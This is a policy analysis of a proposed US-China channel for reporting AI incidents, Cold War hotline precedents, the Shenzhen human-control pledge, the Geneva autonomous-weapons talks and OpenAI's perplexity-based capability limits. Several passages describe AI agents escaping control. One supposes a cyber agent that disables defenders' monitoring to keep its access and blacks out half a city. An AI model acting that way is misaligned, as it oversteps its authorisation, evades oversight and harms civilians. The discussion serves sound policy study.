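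Before the United States reports an incident, someone there must decide that it meets a threshold for reporting. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. A threshold could depend on the effect (an agent has entered the other country's critical infrastructure) or on the cause (a developer has lost control of a model). If it is too low, the channel will fill with minor incidents. Anthropic's review of its test runs found that about one in 23,500 had entered a real organisation's systems. At that rate, a million such runs might produce about 43 cases, nearly all of them minor and few of them in China. If the threshold is too high, the first message will arrive after the damage is done. Governments also depend on companies to tell them about incidents, so a slow company delays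 any warning sent through the channel. OpenAI took 84 days to warn Australia. The industry may be ahead of the diplomats on this, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council in September for fast, shared incident reporting.

The warning has to go to a named office that is staffed around the clock. Finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, but a treasury secretary is a poor choice to receive an overnight call about a port's computers. The office should also outlast the officials who run it. The Geneva channel of 2024 and the State Department post behind it did not survive the change of president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

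Next, the Chinese duty officer must be able to tell that the message is genuine. A minister's voice is now easy to fake, and a third party might send false reassurance during a real attack. The usual remedy is for the two governments to exchange keys in person beforehand, so that each can check the other's digital signature, which nobody else can produce. The line should also run on equipment separate from the networks that an agent is likely to have entered.

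The governments must also set a time limit and agree on when it starts, because the company may suspect a problem at noon, confirm it at three and understand it a week later. A reasonable rule might require a short alert within an hour of the government learning of the incident, with a fuller account to follow. Waiting for a complete explanation would make the reports more careful, but they would arrive too late for anyone in Ningbo to use.

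The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good model for what the alert should contain. Governments negotiated it after the Soviet Union was slow to admit the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and both the United States and China later joined. It lists what a country must report, including the time and place of the accident, the facility involved, the assumed cause and how the release may develop. For an escaped AI agent, the alert would include when it got out, which addresses it is using, what its operators had told it to do, which passwords it has, whether it is still running and how to stop it.

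Finally, both countries need to know how China will respond to the message. China might acknowledge the alert within minutes, preserve its records and hold off any retaliation for an agreed period while its engineers check the details. The United States might promise to shut down the agent and take questions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so either could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In China, Tsinghua CISS has expressed the same fear.

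Very little of this was public before the Shenzhen summit.

| Requirement | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents; national security events in the first American proposal | A definition or any examples |
| Named office | Nothing | The office on each side and who staffs it |
| Authentication | Nothing | How to recognise a genuine message |
| Time limit | Alerts should be prompt | A deadline and the moment it starts |
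| Minimum contents | The sender reports on its own models | What the alert must include |
| Agreed response | Nothing | What the recipient does and what both sides refrain from doing |

Officials may have filled some of the gaps in private, since governments rarely publish details such as how they authenticate messages. A private agreement wouldn't be enough for the threshold, because AI companies would have to apply it and can't follow a secret rule.

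### What made the Cold War channels work

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the AI channel to a "red telephone". The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages, and in June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct link. Each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret a leader's tone of voice in a hurry. Each supplied the other with coding tapes through its embassy to authenticate messages, and operators tested the line around the clock with harmless texts.

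The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it from a carrier. Soviet leaders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to explain that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, passed the message to Egypt. Johnson's message was easy to believe partly because the crews of Soviet ships following the American fleet could see where the aircraft went.

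A less famous agreement, from 1971, is closer to what Bessent proposed. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. This threshold is usable because it identifies the object (a nuclear weapon), the event (a possible detonation) and the shared danger (nuclear war), and because it applies before anyone has worked out the cause.

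The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further and regulated behaviour. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close quarters, sometimes colliding, and their pilots flew mock attacks on each other's ships. The agreement banned simulated attacks, set out signals for ships manoeuvring near each other and let the two navies complain to each other directly through their attachés. It did not limit either side's fleet. Naval officers met regularly to review it, even when relations were very bad, including after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Dangerous encounters became rarer. The agreement was signed by John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet navy, who could each order their own service to comply. Bessent and He, by contrast, command no AI agents, and most of the models in question belong to private companies.

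The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, mostly exchanged routine notices about missile launches and weapons movements. Staff worked in shifts and sent the notices in standard formats. The two sides exchanged more than 25,000 under the New START treaty alone. Hardly any were urgent, but the operators knew the equipment worked, and both governments became used to receiving accurate notices from each other. When Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, it said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement.

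Each of these arrangements had a permanent office or service behind it and dealt with a narrow subject on which both governments expected to gain. None depended on trust in the other's intentions, since each country went on building weapons aimed at the other. When a message concerned ships or missiles, the recipient could usually check it by other means. Such independent checking will be the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for software.

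### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The American record with China is much worse. The two countries agreed on a presidential hotline in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake. Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island, and American officials spent hours looking for somebody in Beijing who would talk to them.

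A telephone link between the defence ministries followed in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained that the hotlines rang for hours in empty rooms. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call the same day, and his Chinese counterpart refused.

One reason for the silence is that Chinese officers seldom have authority to speak in a crisis before the leadership has decided its position. Beijing also uses silence as a protest. And Chinese strategists have long suspected that a reliable crisis line would encourage the United States to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China's coast.

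Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw a more hopeful lesson from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They want a standing dialogue on AI incidents along the same lines, with regular meetings and a narrow scope. The precedent partly supports them. The meetings did not prevent the collision of 2001, and China suspended them when they would have been most useful, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But the practice survived, and the meetings resumed in 2024.

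Beijing may also be more willing to accept an AI warning than the calls it refused. Austin wanted to talk about a Chinese balloon, which would have put his Chinese counterpart on the defensive. A warning that an American AI agent is loose in a Chinese port would give Beijing information it wants, without requiring a conversation. In the Belgrade case, however, Jiang refused to speak to Clinton even though Clinton was calling to apologise. This suggests sending written alerts to technicians first, so that they can start work while leaders decide how to respond.

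In September 2026 security experts from both countries proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI, AsiaOne reported. The nuclear comparison fits both of Tianjiao Jiang's concerns, which are a shared definition of human control and cyber defences that retaliate automatically. The 1971 agreement relied on a common description of the event, and the nuclear powers have an interest in giving a person time to question an alarm. For the AI channel, this might mean that an authenticated alert automatically switches the recipient's defences from counter-attack to containment. However, Washington and Beijing would be starting without the satellites and inspectors of the Cold War. Carla Freeman also expects that Beijing might need days to agree on a response, and the safeguard has to work in minutes, so both governments would have to decide most of their response in advance.

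### How much a warning is worth

The value of an alert can be worked out roughly with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Go back to Ningbo. Let p be the chance, in a Chinese official's judgment, that the intrusion is a deliberate American attack. Let h be how often a sender whose agent had escaped by accident would send a warning, and a how often an attacker would send the same warning as a trick. After a warning arrives,

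chance of attack = (a × p) / (a × p + h × (1 − p))

Suppose the official starts by putting the chance of an attack at 50 percent. An accidental sender would give a warning 80 percent of the time and an attacker 30 percent. The warning lowers the chance of an attack to 0.15 / 0.55, or about 27 percent. Suppose the warning also comes with evidence, such as the passwords that the agent is using and a command that shuts it down. An accidental sender could still manage this 80 percent of the time, but an attacker only 5 percent. The chance of an attack then falls to about 6 percent. If attackers send warnings as often as accidental senders do, it stays at 50 percent.

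All these numbers are invented, but they allow some useful comparisons, including with a more suspicious official who starts at 90 percent.

| What the official receives | Accidental sender does this | Attacker does this | Chance of attack, from 50% | Chance of attack, from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning alone | 80% | 30% | 27% | 77% |
| A warning with evidence | 80% | 5% | 6% | 36% |
| A warning that attackers send just as often | 80% | 80% | 50% | 90% |
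| No warning, if warnings come at the first row's rates | 20% | 70% | 78% | 97% |

If the threshold for retaliating is 50 percent, as it is when wrongly retaliating would be as bad as wrongly holding back, a warning restrains the suspicious official only if it comes with evidence. Evidence therefore matters most when suspicion is high, which is also when governments are least inclined to share it.

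The bottom row shows a drawback of having a channel at all. Once a government has promised to warn of accidents, its silence looks like guilt. That inference is fair if the government knew about the accident. But if the company had not yet noticed that its agent was missing, or was still consulting its lawyers, the victim would draw the wrong conclusion with more certainty than if no channel existed. A promise to send alerts is therefore dangerous unless the government also requires its companies to report accidents to it quickly.

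A message is stronger evidence of good faith the more often honest senders would send it compared with attackers. Friendly wording doesn't help, because an attacker can write it too. Sharing information that would ruin an attack does help, since a government that really wanted to shut down Ningbo would lose its access by handing over the passwords. This would not be perfect proof, because an attacker with two agents in the port might sacrifice one to protect the other, so the example allows for 5 percent instead of zero. The port's own engineers must also be able to test the evidence within minutes, without taking an American's word for it.

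A record of accurate warnings also helps, because a government that lied once through the channel would be much less likely to be believed when it next sent a true warning. But such a record takes years to build. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests beginning with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and reports of small accidents would suit that well. If a test agent gets onto a university's server, for example, a government has little to gain by lying about it, and the university can check every detail against its own logs.

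## Human control of weapons at Shenzhen and Geneva, November 2026

On Friday 20 November 2026, Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. That same day, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and the American and Russian delegations were resisting one. The conference ended before dawn on Saturday without a mandate to negotiate, an outcome the United States had helped to bring about despite endorsing human control in principle that week.

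### What the two governments published about Shenzhen

Bessent counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. He described it in three ways during the interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026):

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
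- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

A rule about "any military decisions" would cover even a single shot, while one limited to launching major operations would cover very little of what happens in a war.

China has not publicly confirmed any of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official English readout, Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but does not mention armed forces or weapons. The readout presents this as Xi's own view. It records the two sides as agreeing on an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", with no details about AI. In the longer Chinese version, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. That version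 names four Chinese officials who attended, none of them from the armed forces. One was Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had discussed the incident channel with Bessent in September.

Xi's wording is stronger than Bessent's in one respect, because controlling a system requires more than being involved in its decisions. But Xi had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September, so the wording is weak evidence that he accepted in Shenzhen anything new about weapons.

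The agreement may be real despite Beijing's silence. In May, China announced an AI dialogue that the American fact sheet had left out, and the dialogue turned out to be real. But both governments published nearly matching sentences on the Lima statement on nuclear weapons and on the incident channel, while the public evidence for Shenzhen is Treasury Secretary Bessent's description of a conversation. The White House published its summary of the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), on the day of the interview, but the Reuters story that AsiaOne carried attributes the agreement to Bessent and cites no document. No signed text on military AI seems to have appeared by early December. A week after the interview, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained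 how the agreement would work.

It is also unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would advance the new dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and on 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Neither government appears to have announced a session since then. The presidents did discuss AI, so both governments could claim to have kept the promise, but Bessent had led people to expect specialists to compare how they test advanced models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which gives officials another chance to publish something.

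### A missile interceptor

If both governments accept Bessent's wording, how much it restrains them will depend on what "involved", "major" and "military action" mean. The easiest way to find out is to apply those terms to particular weapons.

A warship's radar, mounted 20 metres above the water, can detect a missile skimming the waves about 28 kilometres away. A missile flying at 700 metres a second would arrive 40 seconds later. If eight came at once, a crew that had to approve each shot would have five seconds per missile. The captain therefore switches the ship's defences to automatic in advance, and the system selects and fires at whatever it classifies as a threat.

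A warship with automatic defences complies with the rule if a person only has to switch on the system, but not if a person has to be involved in each decision to fire. The two governments are very unlikely to have meant the stricter sense, because both American and Chinese warships carry such defences and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts many of them from senior review. Many older systems follow fixed rules written decades ago, and it is unclear whether those count as "SI".

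A limit on "major" actions helps only if somebody can recognise them beforehand. Shooting down one missile might not seem to count as major, but the system may misidentify its target, as the Patriot batteries did in Iraq in 2003. If it destroyed a Chinese airliner, the result would be major even though the decision had looked routine.

### A drone swarm with one launch order

An officer orders 200 drones to destroy any armoured vehicles they find in a 20-kilometre square during the next hour. After that one order, the drones may choose 200 targets.

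The swarm passes Bessent's test about launching because a human launched the operation. It also passes his test about autonomy, whether one action means the whole mission or a single strike. The whole mission is a major action, but an officer ordered it. In a single strike, the drone chose the target by itself, but destroying one vehicle is a minor action.

Only the rule about "any military decisions" could stop it, and only if a person had to approve every strike. One officer approving all 200 strikes would have 18 seconds for each, which is too little to examine a target properly. Ten officers sharing the work would have three minutes per strike, which might be enough. A strict rule would therefore require more officers, but it could be workable as long as the radio links worked. Where jamming cuts those links, as it does in Ukraine, the army would have to give up the strikes.

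"Involved" also doesn't specify when or for how long a person must be involved. If a ceasefire begins after twenty minutes, or the vehicles drive into a town, the officer's order no longer fits the situation. A person who was involved at the start may be unable to stop what follows.

### An automated cyber operation

A military unit tells an AI agent to enter a rival's electricity company, copy its network plans and keep its access. The company's technicians notice the intrusion. To avoid losing access, the agent disables their monitoring computers, and half a city loses power.

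A person approved the spying, and the agent then decided on the disruption itself. Copying documents would not normally count as a major military action, but a blackout might, so the operation may have become major only after the last human decision. It may not count as military if an intelligence ministry or a hired contractor was running the agent. People can also be "involved" while doing very little, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, where Claude did most of the work.

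In the CNBC interview, Bessent discussed cyberattacks as part of the competition with China. He argued that the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He did not suggest that the agreement on human involvement covered such attacks, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover them.

The only thing every version of Bessent's wording would forbid is an AI system starting a large attack that nobody ordered. No great power is known to want such a system. But the pledge goes beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons, and it might help officials in either capital argue against automating a retaliatory missile strike. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the pledge. The Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met, and the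 Chinese readout contains no sign that this was an obstacle.

### The three-power declaration

Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and on 19 November he, Trump and Xi issued a joint "peace declaration". *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) does not list AI among the declaration's contents. The three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without giving a date. They also backed UN reform, larger fuel supplies and immunity for state officials in international courts. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the decisions.

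The declaration could easily have included a sentence about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, since the United States and China had already agreed on one in Lima. If the declaration does leave it out, Russia still has no part in that commitment. The promised nuclear dialogue could cover AI in early-warning systems, but China has long resisted formal nuclear talks with the United States and Russia.

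### Votes and texts before Geneva

The CCW review conference followed several years of growing support for a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. A year later it adopted another by 164 to 6. The United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, joined Russia in voting against this one, and China abstained.

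The United States had also become less supportive of voluntary agreements. At the REAIM summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of non-binding principles. Neither the United States nor China endorsed them, although the United States had endorsed the blueprint from the 2024 Seoul summit.

The CCW's expert group was meanwhile finishing its three-year mandate. At the start of its March session, more than 40 states supported negotiations based on the group's draft. By the end of the week more than 70 did, after a group of African states and others joined, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus, its chair later told a United Nations session. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament described the result as agreement on the basic elements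 for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use.

Despite agreement on a definition, it remained unclear whether anyone had used the weapons. Burkhalter reported for Swissinfo that in August the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that they had ever been used. Yet the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), published the same month, called autonomous weapons "already a reality". Both statements can be true if the ICRC was counting systems such as missile interceptors, and the uncertainty was about weapons that select people as targets.

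The September report left the question of a treaty to the review conference. On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, proposed a strict timetable, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called for states to finish negotiating by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, so even this timetable would have missed their target.

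### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

A Russian objection over the rights of observers disrupted the opening of the conference on Monday 16 November (Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026)). Much of the later bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so this account is more reliable on the wording of successive drafts than on anyone's motives. Reuters independently saw one draft, and the phrase it quoted about progressively developing further rules matches Løvold's version of Friday's text.

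| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly setting out existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
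| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | An instrument |

By 2:00 on Saturday the supporters of a treaty had given up the promise of a binding result. Russia still reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both disappeared in the next ninety minutes. Delegates told one another that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference finished just before 5:00, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

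Løvold also blames the United States for gradually weakening the text together with Russia. Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) that delegates from both countries gathered around the Swiss chair on Friday as the original deadline approached. But the last two changes in the table appear to be Russia's. No public evidence establishes whether the United States would have blocked the 2:00 text if Russia had let it through.

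The verb matters less than the headlines suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. But that mandate named a convention as the goal. Replacing "protocol" with "instrument" weakened the Geneva text more than the verb did, because an instrument can be either a treaty or a non-binding statement of intentions.

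### What states may do in 2027 and 2028

Under the new mandate, the expert group will spend two years drafting. It will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told Sputnik the work would clarify which weapons should be prohibited under humanitarian law and which could be regulated instead. So the group can still discuss prohibitions, although the mandate no longer mentions them.

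Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new mandate partly supports them, as it is a modest advance on the previous one. The group previously had to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*). It now has to write the instrument itself, a complete document that governments could adopt.

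Supporters of a treaty thought the advance was far too small. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said states had only agreed to talk "for the 14th year". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but admitted that it could also look disappointing.

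Tegmark understates the change in the mandate, but the critics are right that any great power can veto a treaty, because the expert group has to agree on the draft by consensus and the convention's members then have to adopt it the same way. Even if no great power blocks it, a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it. An agreement adopted at the end of 2028 could therefore not enter into force before the middle of 2029, and it would bind only the states that had joined.

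Some supporters still preferred this to nothing. Brazil was part of a group of seven countries that wanted a binding protocol, with Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. On the last day its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, warned that leaving "with empty hands" would be terrible. Others, including Løvold, concluded that states would have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, which would remove the veto but also let the great powers stay away.

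The number of countries that want binding rules depends on what counts as support. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count from the middle of the conference. Jurist describes that count as covering states that support negotiating such an instrument or are open to it. Reuters put the number of supporters at about 100. Only 50 had signed the October statement, a much more specific commitment with a timetable for 2027. If all 98 belong to the convention, they make up 77 percent of its 128 members, enough to win under most voting rules.

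### Why Washington and Moscow object

American officials prefer voluntary norms and largely want each state to set its own controls in line with existing international humanitarian law. Russia also argues that this law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 paper that its delegation cited in Geneva, Russia told the expert group that states must balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests.

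The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks and attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They apply whether a commander uses a drone or a rifle. A weapon that cannot be used within these rules is already illegal, even without a new treaty.

The Red Cross replies that users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". If so, a commander cannot properly weigh the expected harm to civilians, because it depends on who is near the target when the weapon fires. A commander who limits the weapon to a small area for half an hour arguably knows enough to make the judgment, and Directive 3000.09 does require limits of time and place. But then the general law needs a more specific rule to make it work. The remaining dispute is over who writes that rule and who may complain when a state breaks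 it.

The American preference for voluntary norms would be more persuasive if Washington had endorsed the ones offered in A Coruña. It may have disliked those principles or the forum, but its position in November left national policy as the main safeguard.

### China's position

China does not belong with the opponents of binding rules. Reuters names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, Løvold and Jurist single out the United States and Russia, and none of the three sources lists China. China also did not block the September report, although it could have.

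This falls well short of support for the treaty that most states wanted. With Russia objecting to every strong draft, China could avoid a treaty without opposing one. Its abstention in the General Assembly also suggests that it wants to remain free to support or oppose a treaty later. A protocol based on China's narrow description of "unacceptable" weapons would restrict it very little, but a ban on every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself might cover drones that it is developing.

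China therefore seems open in principle to a binding treaty, if it is narrow. During the drafting in 2027 and 2028, the group will have to decide which weapons to prohibit, and China will have to say whether it accepts a wider list than its own.

### How a state can accept the pledge and refuse the treaty

The simplest explanation is that the Shenzhen pledge, as Bessent described it, requires the United States to give up nothing it is known to want. It can keep its interceptors, swarms and cyber agents. A treaty would need definitions, and each definition would rule out some weapon. Other governments and courts could also interpret a treaty's text, whereas Washington and Beijing can each decide for themselves what "involved" means in the pledge.

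Doubts about the other side then matter much more. Suppose a government values its rival's restraint at 10 and its own freedom to use autonomous weapons at 4. It expects to gain from a treaty only if it thinks the rival is more than 40 percent likely to comply. If it gives up nothing by making a pledge, even a small chance that the rival will be more careful makes the pledge worthwhile. A government can therefore sincerely believe in human control and still refuse to be bound by it, because it may think that it would obey the treaty and its rival would not.

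An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, which then binds later presidents. But Trump could make the Shenzhen pledge in a conversation, and his successor can drop it without telling anyone. The pledge is also between two leaders who treat each other as equals, while in Geneva more than a hundred smaller states were asking the strongest military powers to give something up.

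Supporters of a treaty can fairly argue that a government which already keeps humans in control should lose nothing by putting this in writing. That argument works if the government means what the Red Cross means by control, but less well if it means a commander's single decision to launch, because the treaty would then take away options it believes it may use. The disagreement in Geneva was therefore partly about the meaning of the words Trump and Xi were using in Shenzhen.

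Washington could easily give the pledge some substance without a treaty by using the Pentagon's overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 to specify which actions are "major" and what a person has to do before they begin.

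## Stronger limits proposed in 2026 and whether compliance could be checked

Under Bessent's version of the Shenzhen pledge, both governments could keep almost every weapon they now have. Several proposals in the autumn of 2026 called for stronger limits, but under most of them, one government would have difficulty finding out whether the other had violated the agreement. The incident channel largely avoids this problem.

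### The Brookings paper on human control

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries should rule out. Both had taken part in a Track II dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019.

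According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. These red lines mostly concern cyber operations, although Jiang's proposed shared definition of human control would also affect autonomous weapons.

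A government that accepted all of these rules could keep all its cyber tools and drones, but it would have to make sure that a person approved certain attacks. The rules are easier to apply than Bessent's phrase "major military actions" because they name the targets. If an AI agent sent to spy on an electricity company blacked out half a city, and nobody had approved an attack, its government would arguably have broken Sisson's rule.

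Agreeing on a definition would be harder. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) found little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or "human-in-the-loop". According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. The United States and China could go ahead without Russia, as they did in Lima, but neither has publicly endorsed the paper. China's obvious negotiator is its foreign ministry's arms control department, which handles both AI and nuclear weapons, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for the subject.

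### Amodei and Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September, the day before Trump met Xi in Washington, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the UN Security Council about people losing control of AI and about AI getting into the wrong hands (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026).

According to Roytburg, Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. That ban has little to do with autonomous weapons or hacking. The alert system would help with unexpected behaviour, and governments could in principle use the verification systems to check compliance with any limit.

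A ban on AI-made biological weapons would also require few new commitments. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited the weapons themselves since 1975, and all three great powers belong to it. But the convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. This shows what can happen without Amodei's second stage, even in the field of his easiest agreement.

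Altman asked for shared standards for the most advanced models and for fast incident reporting. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. States would have to make their companies test models and report accidents, mainly to address capability jumps and unexpected behaviour.

Any of the three great powers can veto a binding Security Council resolution, and Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. There was also suspicion about who would benefit commercially. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification suits a few well-funded companies best. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that the greater risk was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When his staff had tried to use closed American models to respond to the July break-in,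 the models' safeguards had blocked them.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

The proposal closest to a cap on AI itself came from OpenAI in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the idea more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI be allowed to exceed human ability by a limited amount, and that the limit could rise as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

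This limit directly addresses capability jumps, but it would bind companies. A state would have to act only if it chose to enforce the limit at home. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the post left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns probabilities to what comes next. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. For N tokens,

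log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7, without predicting what they will be.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their models' perplexity scores hard to compare. Suppose two models each give the same word a probability of 1/16. If one model treats the word as two tokens, its perplexity per token is 4, the square root of 16. If the other splits it into four tokens, its perplexity per token is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit because they use many more tokens per word. Calculating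 perplexity per character instead of per token, on the same text, would mostly solve the problem.

Anthropic's chief science officer raised objections that are harder to resolve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's scores and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan pointed out that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. Anthropic thinks a perplexity limit would give companies a reason to get more out of that stage, which has its own safety problems. Companies could also use the time spent waiting at the limit to find better ways to train models.

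*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are points on Epoch AI's index, which has lately risen by about 14 a year, the gap equals about 19 months of progress. A company could stop just short of a perplexity limit and still make a gain of that size.

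Still, perplexity has an advantage over the older measure, the amount of computing used in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who observed that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A more efficient method can lower a model's perplexity without using more chips, so a limit on perplexity would catch gains that a limit on computing would miss.

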